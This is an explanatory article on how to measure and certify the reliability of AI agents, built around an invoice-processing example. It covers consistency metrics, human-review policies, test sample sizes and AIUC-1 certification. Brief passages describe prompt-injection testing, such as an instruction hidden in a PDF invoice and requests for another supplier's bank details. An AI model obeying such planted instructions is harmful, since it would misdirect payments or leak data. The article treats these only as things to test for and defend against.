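Real agents fall between these two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs and completed 47.5 percent of tasks in all 20. It was closer to agent B, because a model with a 66.5 percent chance on every task would have completed almost none of them in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B was closer to agent A, completing 89.4 percent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5 by nine percentage points on average success but by 30 on tasks completed in all 20 runs.

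The agent with the higher average can also be less consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 percent. Astra earned full credit in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. Opus succeeded at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A programmer who can test several attempts might therefore prefer Opus, while a team that has to use the first attempt might prefer Astra.

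Extra runs do not make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points, but a tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have calculated 2.5. Likewise, a finance team that tested an agent on 20 invoices, 20 times each, would learn a lot about how it handles those invoices but little about how it handles other kinds.

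### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Success on repeated runs is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures in four dimensions, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

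The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. All the measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

**Consistency** is the average of three scores. One is outcome consistency. Another compares the agent's actions across runs, both the mix of actions and their order. The third covers resources such as time and cost:

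resource consistency = exp(−V)

V is the average variation between runs as a fraction of the mean. An agent whose costs typically varied by 50 percent of their mean would score 0.61.

Outcome consistency was low to moderate for all the models. Agents took similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their resource use varied most on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model can find more ways to do a task.

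Variation in an agent's path can be harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Agents that chose the same tools in the same order across runs succeeded more often, but variation in the details they gave those tools had no significant effect. The invoice agent could word its search for an order differently each time without harm. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a company may leave the path scores out of the average if it values flexibility.

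**Robustness** is how well an agent's success rate holds up when conditions change:

robustness = success rate after the change ÷ normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1

The researchers simulated tool failures, changed the format of data and the names of fields, and reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations. An agent that fell from 90 to 81 percent after a rewording would score 0.9 (81 divided by 90).

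Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the prompt lowered some models' scores more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different web search. A finance team should therefore test agents with requests worded the way its clerks write them, such as "pls sort 1047 today".

The good scores for tool failures deserve some caution. The test software was set to disrupt 20 percent of calls, but the published pseudocode retries each disrupted call up to three times before the agent sees an error. At the stated recovery rates, the agent would see only about 2 percent of calls fail. The study also does not test resistance to deliberate attacks, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures, lists as a separate kind of robustness. A high score therefore does not show that an agent would ignore instructions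 hidden in an invoice.

**Predictability** is whether an agent's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is whether the ratings match the success rate. To measure it, the researchers sorted tasks into groups by confidence:

calibration = 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate

Larger groups count for more in the average. If an agent is 90 percent confident about 1,000 invoices and gets 700 right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

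Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is the probability that a random success has a higher confidence rating than a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every invoice and gets 90 percent right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give a clerk no help in choosing which invoices to check. The overall predictability score, based on a formula called the Brier score, combines both qualities:

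predictability = 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent listed on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* succeeded on 80 percent of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination. A company that sent that agent's low-confidence cases to a clerk would do little better than choosing cases at random.

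Errors in a benchmark can distort these scores too. When the researchers included the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability fell for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

**Safety** here means how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

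Each violation is given a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that committed the most serious kind of violation in 1 percent of runs would still score 0.99. If it handled 10,000 invoices a month, it would commit 100 such violations a month.

Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would also worry a finance team most. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken the rules and how serious each violation was. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that a model acting as a judge can be more lenient with some agents than with others, so small differences between safety scores may not be real.

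A company can treat the other dimensions the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting every measure separately and setting a minimum for each before the test runs begin. The finance team could then reject an agent that pays suppliers twice, however consistent it was.

### Whether reliability has improved with accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it rose only slightly over about two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to the tracker, they were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The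 tracker has no results for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

Whether the improvement is small depends partly on the scale. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability scores span only 0.18, but the most reliable agent is 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the least reliable agent's gap of 0.31. More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92.

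Some of that correlation comes from the formulas. An agent that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.91 for predictability. One that is always 50 percent confident and right half the time scores 0.75, although both are perfectly calibrated and neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The overall score is therefore less independent of accuracy than the researchers intended, and a deployer will learn more from the separate measures. For instance, the least accurate agent in the table scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly by failing the same tasks every time.

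Other evidence suggests that better models can make agents much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of software failures, running each case three times. With a stronger model, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36 percent to 7–8 percent.

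Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold on each. There were only 26 airline tasks, so a success rate near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points as an estimate for similar tasks, even if repeating a task always gives the same result. The researchers also switched off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent.

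Readers should also check which version of the study a figure comes from. In an early version, the formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to any task with mixed results, even if the agent succeeded in four of five attempts. The corrected formula gives 0.36 in that case. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark.

### Small errors over many steps

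An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so even a low error rate per step can matter. If every step has the same independent chance p of being right, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of success after n steps is

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would process a ten-step invoice correctly about 90 percent of the time and complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps.

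Agents fail more often on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs, and average success fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest. Three models still succeeded at least 79.8 percent of the time on the longest tasks, while Mistral Nemo's success rate fell from 53.5 to 8.1 percent.

The formula overstates failure when agents notice and repair their mistakes. If the invoice agent misreads an order number, finds no such order and reads the PDF again, it needs only a few extra steps. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5 percent chance of making the damage permanent. Without repairs, about 10 percent of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25 percent chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60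 percent do. The rates are invented, but the example shows that an agent can become much more reliable by repairing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

Agents seem to fix mistakes mainly when they get an error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they often left out steps when no error message prompted them. The invoice agent would get an error message if the warehouse system were down, but probably not if it had typed 1041 instead of 1047.

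Wang and colleagues looked for missed warnings in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the task failed, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. A Claude model did the annotation, so the percentages are approximate. The study cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and went on to succeed.

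*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that catching the first error matters more than making errors rarer, and that a signal from outside the agent can help. For the invoice agent, a separate program could read the invoice number from the PDF and compare it with the ledger before any payment goes out.

An agent can cause further harm when it tries to fix a failure. If the bank's confirmation of a payment gets lost and the agent sends the payment again, the supplier gets paid twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53 percent of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent when each request carried a unique key that let the receiving system recognise a repeat. The key has to stay the same when the agent writes the request again.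 If the software built the key from the invoice number, an agent that read 1041 the first time and 1047 the second would still pay twice.

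## Deciding how much human review an agent needs

An agent that makes mistakes can still save work if people review the right cases. The finance team needs an oversight policy, a rule for which invoices go to a clerk, and evidence that the agent and the clerks together meet the team's target. The review rate is the share of cases that go to a person. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, a review rate of zero leaves about 1,000 errors a month, and a rate of 100 percent saves the clerks little time.

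### The READY method

The data company Scale AI published a method for choosing an oversight policy in September 2026. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, call it Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. The finance team would use it as follows:

1. Define success for this workflow. An invoice might count as a success if the supplier, amount and budget are right and the agent checked the warehouse record before paying.
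2. Run the agent on a sample of past invoices. Record whether each run succeeded, what it cost and how confident the agent was.
3. Set some of the invoices aside. On the rest, find the cheapest policy that meets the target, such as "review every invoice with confidence below 85 percent".
4. Freeze the policy.
5. Apply it to the invoices set aside. The policy qualifies only if the 95 percent lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

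The lower bound is a cautious estimate of reliability, calculated to exceed the true value in at most 5 percent of samples. The team needs unseen invoices because a threshold that did best on one set of cases did so partly by luck. If the policy fails, the team cannot adjust it and try again on the same invoices, since they would no longer be unseen.

In the simplest version, a clerk sees an invoice only after the agent has finished. Changing the threshold then doesn't change what the agent did, so the team can try hundreds of thresholds on one set of saved runs. If clerks can step in halfway, for example to tell the agent which order to use, the team has to run or simulate the agent again for each policy. Chatrath and colleagues have not yet tested that version.

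Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive says AI is often too unreliable for critical work, according to Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026). But the method is public, so a company can check the arithmetic itself.

### How useful confidence reduces review

The reliability of the agent and the clerks together is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

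Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Suppose the finance team is comparing two new agents, X and Y, which are both right on 90 percent of invoices. Agent X is right on 97 percent of the 70 percent of invoices it is most confident about. Agent Y's confidence says nothing about whether it is right. The clerks resolve 98 percent of the invoices they review. If they review the 30 percent that agent X is least confident about, the result is

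R = 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 97.3%

The 3,000 invoices that the clerks review each month contain about 790 of agent X's 1,000 errors. After review, 60 of these invoices are still wrong, and another 210 errors are in invoices nobody checked. With agent Y, the same amount of review would find only about as many errors as checking invoices at random.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 90% | 90% |
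| Accuracy on the 70% it is most confident about | 97% | 90% |
| Errors left each month at a 30% review rate | 270 | 760 |
| Review rate needed to reach 97.3% | 30% | About 91% |

If each review costs $3 in clerk time and the model costs $2,600 a month, agent X costs about $11,600 a month at 97.3 percent reliability and agent Y costs about $30,000. Even with a free model, agent Y would cost more than twice as much as agent X.

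More review would not make the system much better. If the clerks reviewed every invoice, 200 errors a month would remain, because they get 2 percent wrong. Compared with full review, using agent X at a 30 percent review rate adds 70 errors a month but removes 7,000 reviews, which saves $21,000. This is worthwhile if an extra error costs less than $300 on average.

The formula gives a reliable result only if the value of h is accurate. Invoices that confuse the agent may also be harder for clerks, and if clerks resolved only 95 percent of agent X's least confident cases, R would fall to 96.4 percent. Reviewers may also miss the agent's errors, so the team should measure h on the cases that the policy sends them.

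### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on audits of hospital records. In one type of case, an agent had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the record, applied the medical standard and answered yes, no, or one of two forms of "indeterminate", with a confidence rating. The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using half to choose each system's threshold and the other half for qualification.

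Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of the cases used to choose the threshold, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its successes from its failures, with a discrimination score of 0.68 against GPT-5.4's 0.60. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

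| System | Accuracy alone | Review rate | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
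| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

The lower bound matters because an estimate can pass the target by luck. GLM-5.2's estimate was just above the target, but with 375 test cases that could easily have been chance. To avoid such cases, the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target when they chose each threshold. With this margin, 95 percent of the policies they tried across all targets qualified, compared with 46 percent without it.

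The review rate at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus had better discrimination than MiniMax-M3 but needed far more review, because many of its cases had the same confidence rating and its review rate could rise only in large steps. A threshold that sent 22.7 percent of cases to review would have given an estimated 77.5 percent on the unseen cases, just above the target. But on the cases used to choose the threshold, it had fallen short of the raised target of 81 percent. The threshold that reached 81 percent on those cases with the least review gave 87.4 percent on the unseen cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different ratings and met the raised target only when every case was reviewed. A company comparing agents should therefore look at several targets.

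The researchers assumed that people would resolve 90 percent of the cases they received, whichever cases those were, but no clinician reviewed any cases for the study. This assumption accounts for about 27 of Sonnet 5's 85.6 points. The researchers also calculated the lowest resolution rate at which each policy would still qualify, which was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4's. A finance team could use the same calculation to set a minimum standard for its clerks.

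Higher reliability targets required much more human review. At a target of 80 percent, people had to review 41.6 percent of cases for Sonnet 5 and 59.2 percent for GPT-5.4. At 85 percent, they had to review more than 90 percent of cases for every system. In *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu present this as a finding that reliability cannot exceed the reviewers' accuracy.

But the figure of 85 percent follows largely from the study's settings. With the five-point margin, a target of 85 percent required an estimate of 90 percent, which was the success rate assumed for the reviewers. No system's accepted work was that accurate, so reaching 90 percent required reviewing almost everything. The average review rate across all targets fell from 53.0 to 38.9 percent when the researchers assumed perfect reviewers, and rose to 76.3 percent when they assumed reviewers who resolved 80 percent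 of cases.

Changing the definition of success had a similar effect. In 21.9 percent of runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, though it sometimes still reached the right verdict. When the researchers counted all these runs as failures, the average review rate rose from 53.0 to 69.8 percent.

### Other ways to choose cases for review

The agent's own confidence rating is convenient, but READY can use anything the company can observe before accepting the work. Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to review, however confident the agent was, and applying the confidence threshold only to the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but the average review rate was slightly lower, at 48.9 percent, because indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time. Similarly, the finance team could send every invoice that covers several orders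 to a clerk if its tests show the agent often gets them wrong.

A company can also train a separate program to predict when the agent is wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tried this in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, using a small open-weight model and 10,705 test questions, nearly all about a short passage of text. The model's own confidence ratings took only eight values. They matched its overall accuracy fairly well, but the answers rated above 50 percent included almost all the wrong ones. Accepting every answer above that threshold gave 82 percent accuracy, hardly better than the model's answers as a whole.

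The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, using examples of right and wrong answers. At the same cut-off, 95 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 76 percent of all correct answers. About 65 percent of all answers would therefore be accepted without review.

This method needs access to the model's internals, which a company has with an open-weight model but normally not with a hosted one. A classifier that uses only the text of the question, passage and answer works with any model, but its discrimination was lower, at 0.80 instead of about 0.88. The internal-state classifier did worse on kinds of question it had not seen in training, so the finance team would need to train one on its own invoices and keep those invoices out of the qualification test.

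### Comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error

A company without a fixed reliability target can calculate a threshold from its costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, start from the agent's probability p of being right. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. A review is therefore worth paying for when

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

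If a review costs $3 and an error costs $60 to fix, a clerk should check every invoice on which the agent has less than a 95 percent chance of being right. That threshold assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If clerks get 2 percent of the invoices they review wrong, it falls to 93 percent, because a review no longer removes all the risk.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested when eight models, not told the costs, would refer a case to a person. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and each prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case. GPT-5-mini referred about half of its cases when the stated accuracy was 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, referred about half when it was 91 percent. Replacing one model with the other might sharply change the workload of a company's clerks, even if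 accuracy stayed the same.

When the researchers stated in the prompt that an error cost four times as much as a referral and allowed more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice in 87.1 percent of cases, up from 64.7 percent. Newer models may do better, but the finance team should still put the threshold in software outside the agent, so that changing the model doesn't alter it.

### How many unseen cases a test needs

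A test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support an error rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, the team needs enough cases that an agent with a 1 percent error rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean result:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 cases without an error, a figure Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For an error rate below 0.1 percent, it takes 2,995. Dividing three by the error rate gives a quick approximation.

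The number rises once errors appear. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify automated control policies, gives the figures needed to claim a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. The same formula gives the figures for the finance team's stricter standard.

| Errors in the test | Cases needed for below 5%, at 90% confidence | Cases needed for below 1%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
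| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

The team should choose the number of cases before it starts. If it extended the test whenever an error appeared, a poor agent would get several chances to pass. The team should also plan for more than the minimum number of cases, because a good agent can easily fail a small test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting all 299 cases right.

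The team needs far more cases to support a target close to the agent's real performance. Suppose it tests agent X's policy on 1,000 unseen invoices. The policy accepts 700, and 679 of those are right. Assuming, as before, that clerks resolve 98 percent of the rest, the estimate is again 97.3 percent, but the lower bound is about 96.4 percent, which supports a target of 96 percent but not 97. To support 97 percent with the same success rates, the team would need roughly 6,000 unseen invoices, more than half a month's work.

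### Why reruns do not count as new cases

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but repeated runs of one invoice tend to give the same result. A common correction is

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is how strongly results on the same task are correlated. If ρ is 1, every rerun of a task gives the same result, so only the number of tasks counts. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had 520 runs of 13 command-line tasks, with a correlation of 0.43. By this correction, those runs were equivalent to about 30 independent runs.

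Ignoring the correlation can make an unsafe policy look safe. Gan and colleagues studied how many agent runs an AI judge could grade without human help while keeping its error rate below a limit. For one set of web tasks, the usual formula indicated that the judge could grade 98 percent of runs alone with at most a 5 percent risk of exceeding the limit. In repeated new samples of tasks, the judge's error rate exceeded the limit 17.5 percent of the time.

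Their solution is to repeatedly draw whole tasks at random, each with all its runs. A policy passes only if its error rate stays within the limit in nearly all the draws. The method gave valid results in simulations with as few as 20 tasks, but the researchers concluded that 13 tasks were too few to support a certificate.

Different invoices can be related too. Suppose the test contains 1,000 invoices, 20 from each of 50 suppliers, and results for the same supplier have a correlation of 0.2. These invoices provide about as much information as 208 independent ones, fewer than the 299 the team needs. READY therefore keeps reruns of a case together and treats related cases as a group. The finance team can get more information from the same number of invoices by including more suppliers.

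### A separate limit for rare, costly failures

The formula for R counts postage charged to the wrong budget and a $400,000 payment to a fraudster as one error each. A policy could therefore meet a 97 percent target and still allow errors that cost more than the agent saves in a year.

READY lets a company add a limit on the probability of a severe failure, or on the average loss in the worst cases, which is called conditional value at risk. If one of 10,000 invoices loses $400,000 and the next 99 worst lose $20 each, the average loss in the worst 1 percent is about $4,020. As with reliability, the company has to set the limit before it sees the results, and a cautious estimate of the risk has to meet it. The clinical-audit study did not apply such a limit. A limit on the worst 1 percent would have been hard to test, because that group includes only about four of the 375 qualification cases.

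Random samples reveal little about rare failures. An agent that makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 cases has a 59 percent chance of completing 520 cases without making it. An agent that makes the mistake half as often has a 77 percent chance, so a test without that mistake barely distinguishes the two.

Kaur recommends tests that are much more likely to fail an unsafe system than a safe one. In one example, a test exposes 90 percent of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases, one clean result from that test provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from random prompts. For the finance team, this means deliberately sending the agent duplicate invoices. If 1 percent of invoices arrive twice, 299 random invoices contain only about three duplicates. To show that the agent pays fewer than 1 percent of duplicates,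 the team needs to test it on 299 duplicates, and the agent must handle all of them correctly.

No practical test is large enough to show that an agent is accurate enough to make the largest payments alone. If an error could lose a whole $60,000 payment and a review costs $3, the cost formula requires the agent to be right 99.995 percent of the time. Demonstrating that accuracy would take about 60,000 independent cases without an error. A person should therefore approve every such payment, however confident the agent is, as the finance team's $50,000 rule already requires.

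## How agents are certified and what a certificate shows

The finance team can test an agent on the company's invoices, but the company's bank and auditor have not seen those tests. A company choosing among five agents probably can't test all of them thoroughly. The bank, the auditor and the company may therefore rely on a certificate from an outside body. Vendors advertise several kinds of certificate, some of which involve no test of the agent.

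### What each kind of certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has policies, has assigned responsibilities and regularly looks for risks. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against ISO/IEC 42001, points out that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. A vendor could hold the certificate while its invoice agent paid some suppliers twice, as long as the vendor had a working process for recording and handling such faults.

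SOC 2 covers the general controls of a company that handles other companies' data, such as a cloud provider or payroll processor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an accounting firm examines the controls. The firm issues a report with its opinion, although vendors often call the report a certificate. According to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively.

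A SOC 2 report must cover security, and the vendor chooses whether it also covers availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. The finance team would care most about processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, so it should check that the report includes it. The AICPA is revising the criteria and will accept comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), so reports that buyers receive in the next few months will follow the existing criteria.

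AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. European law adds a fourth kind of evidence, the conformity assessment, for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who examines it | What the finance team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | The vendor has a system for managing AI risks |
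| SOC 2 | A service provider's general controls | An accounting firm | The vendor's controls over customer data were well designed and, in a Type 2 report, worked |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent or group of agents | AIUC runs the tests and a separate firm audits | The agent met AIUC's requirements, including tests against attacks |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | Usually the provider itself | The provider declares that the system meets the legal requirements |

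### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Schellman, the first firm allowed to audit against the standard, describes a process that would look like this for the vendor of an invoice agent:

1. **Scoping.** The vendor defines which agent it wants to certify. A vendor with several agents would normally start with the riskiest, such as one that can make payments.
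2. **Gap review.** AIUC compares the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard.
3. **Repairs.** AIUC helps the vendor write missing policies and add missing safeguards.
4. **Tests.** AIUC attacks the agent and looks for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs.
5. **Audit.** A separate firm reviews the evidence and decides whether it meets the standard. Sensiba says that this includes production code, configuration and logs.
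6. **Certificate.** AIUC issues it.
7. **Retests.** AIUC tests the agent again at least every quarter, and the audit is annual.

In the fourth step, a tester might hide an instruction in a PDF invoice or ask the agent for another supplier's bank details. This resembles the hostile testing that the finance team should do before deployment, so a good certificate could save its security staff some work. But Schellman's list of risks does not include failure to apply a customer's own payment policy, so the agent could resist every attack and still accept a price difference of 4 percent when the customer's limit is 2 percent.

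Schellman (2026) describes the tests as thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. The number seems to vary by agent. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of aIQ Capture, an agent-based platform that KPMG developed. These tests covered invented facts, high-risk subjects, unsafe content and hidden instructions, among other things. KPMG does not report how many the platform failed.

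Even a perfect result on 900 tests would leave some uncertainty. If the tests were independent and split evenly among four kinds of problem, passing all 225 of each kind would support a failure rate below about 1.3 percent for that kind, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would apply only to attacks like those in the test. A fraudster who found an attack that worked would keep using it, so a low average failure rate offers less protection against attacks than against ordinary mistakes.

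### Changing requirements and certified agents

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to a reseller's listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls for the January 2026 version. The figures are hard to compare because one requirement can involve several controls and AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

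The requirements fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. All seven requirements in the data and privacy group are mandatory, according to Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*. In other groups, a vendor may be able to leave out controls that a buyer considers important, so the buyer should ask which optional controls the audit included.

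The first quarterly revision of 2026 changed 26 requirements, about half the total, according to *AIUC-1*, an entry in an online wiki. The revision also labelled the types of required evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. The second revision focused on agents' permissions, risks from outside suppliers, and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Two agents certified six months apart may therefore have met noticeably different standards, so a buyer comparing them needs to know the version of the standard each one met as well as the certification date.

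Certified companies include Fin, which sells customer-service agents; Harvey, which sells legal AI; and Cursor and Lovable, whose products write software. BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, is the closest example to the invoice agent. In November 2026 it announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A platform can contain many agents, so a customer would still have to find out which of them AIUC tested and what those agents could do.

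Buyers can also look for certified vendors in the STAR Registry, a public list run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance added AIUC-1 to the registry in June (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The listing makes certificates easier to find, but it is a weak independent endorsement because AIUC says it developed the standard with the Alliance.

### Who accredits the auditors

An accreditation body checks whether auditors are competent to apply a standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman and Sensiba to audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman mentioned its ANAB accreditation when it announced that it could audit against AIUC-1, so a reader could easily conclude that ANAB had approved it for both standards.

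AIUC itself accredits the AIUC-1 auditors. Sensiba (2026) calls AIUC "the accrediting body" and describes its own accreditation. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, while AIUC observed. After this "witness audit", Sensiba announced its full accreditation on November 4. Schellman's announcement is consistent with AIUC being the accreditor, since it mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001.

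Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors. The British standards organisation BSI also audits operational controls for the scheme, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Several of these are established firms with reputations to protect, but an auditor could be reluctant to criticise AIUC's tests because it would lose this business if AIUC dropped it.

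The AICPA may bring some outside authority to agent certification. In October 2026 it announced a joint certification with AIUC, which the two organisations call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1. The scheme is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes.

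The combination would be convenient for the finance team because one package could cover both the vendor's data controls and attacks on the agent. Accountants also have professional rules on independence from the companies they examine, but those rules would not by themselves separate AIUC's roles as author of the standard, tester and insurer.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails many applicants, it may lose both certification fees and insurance customers.

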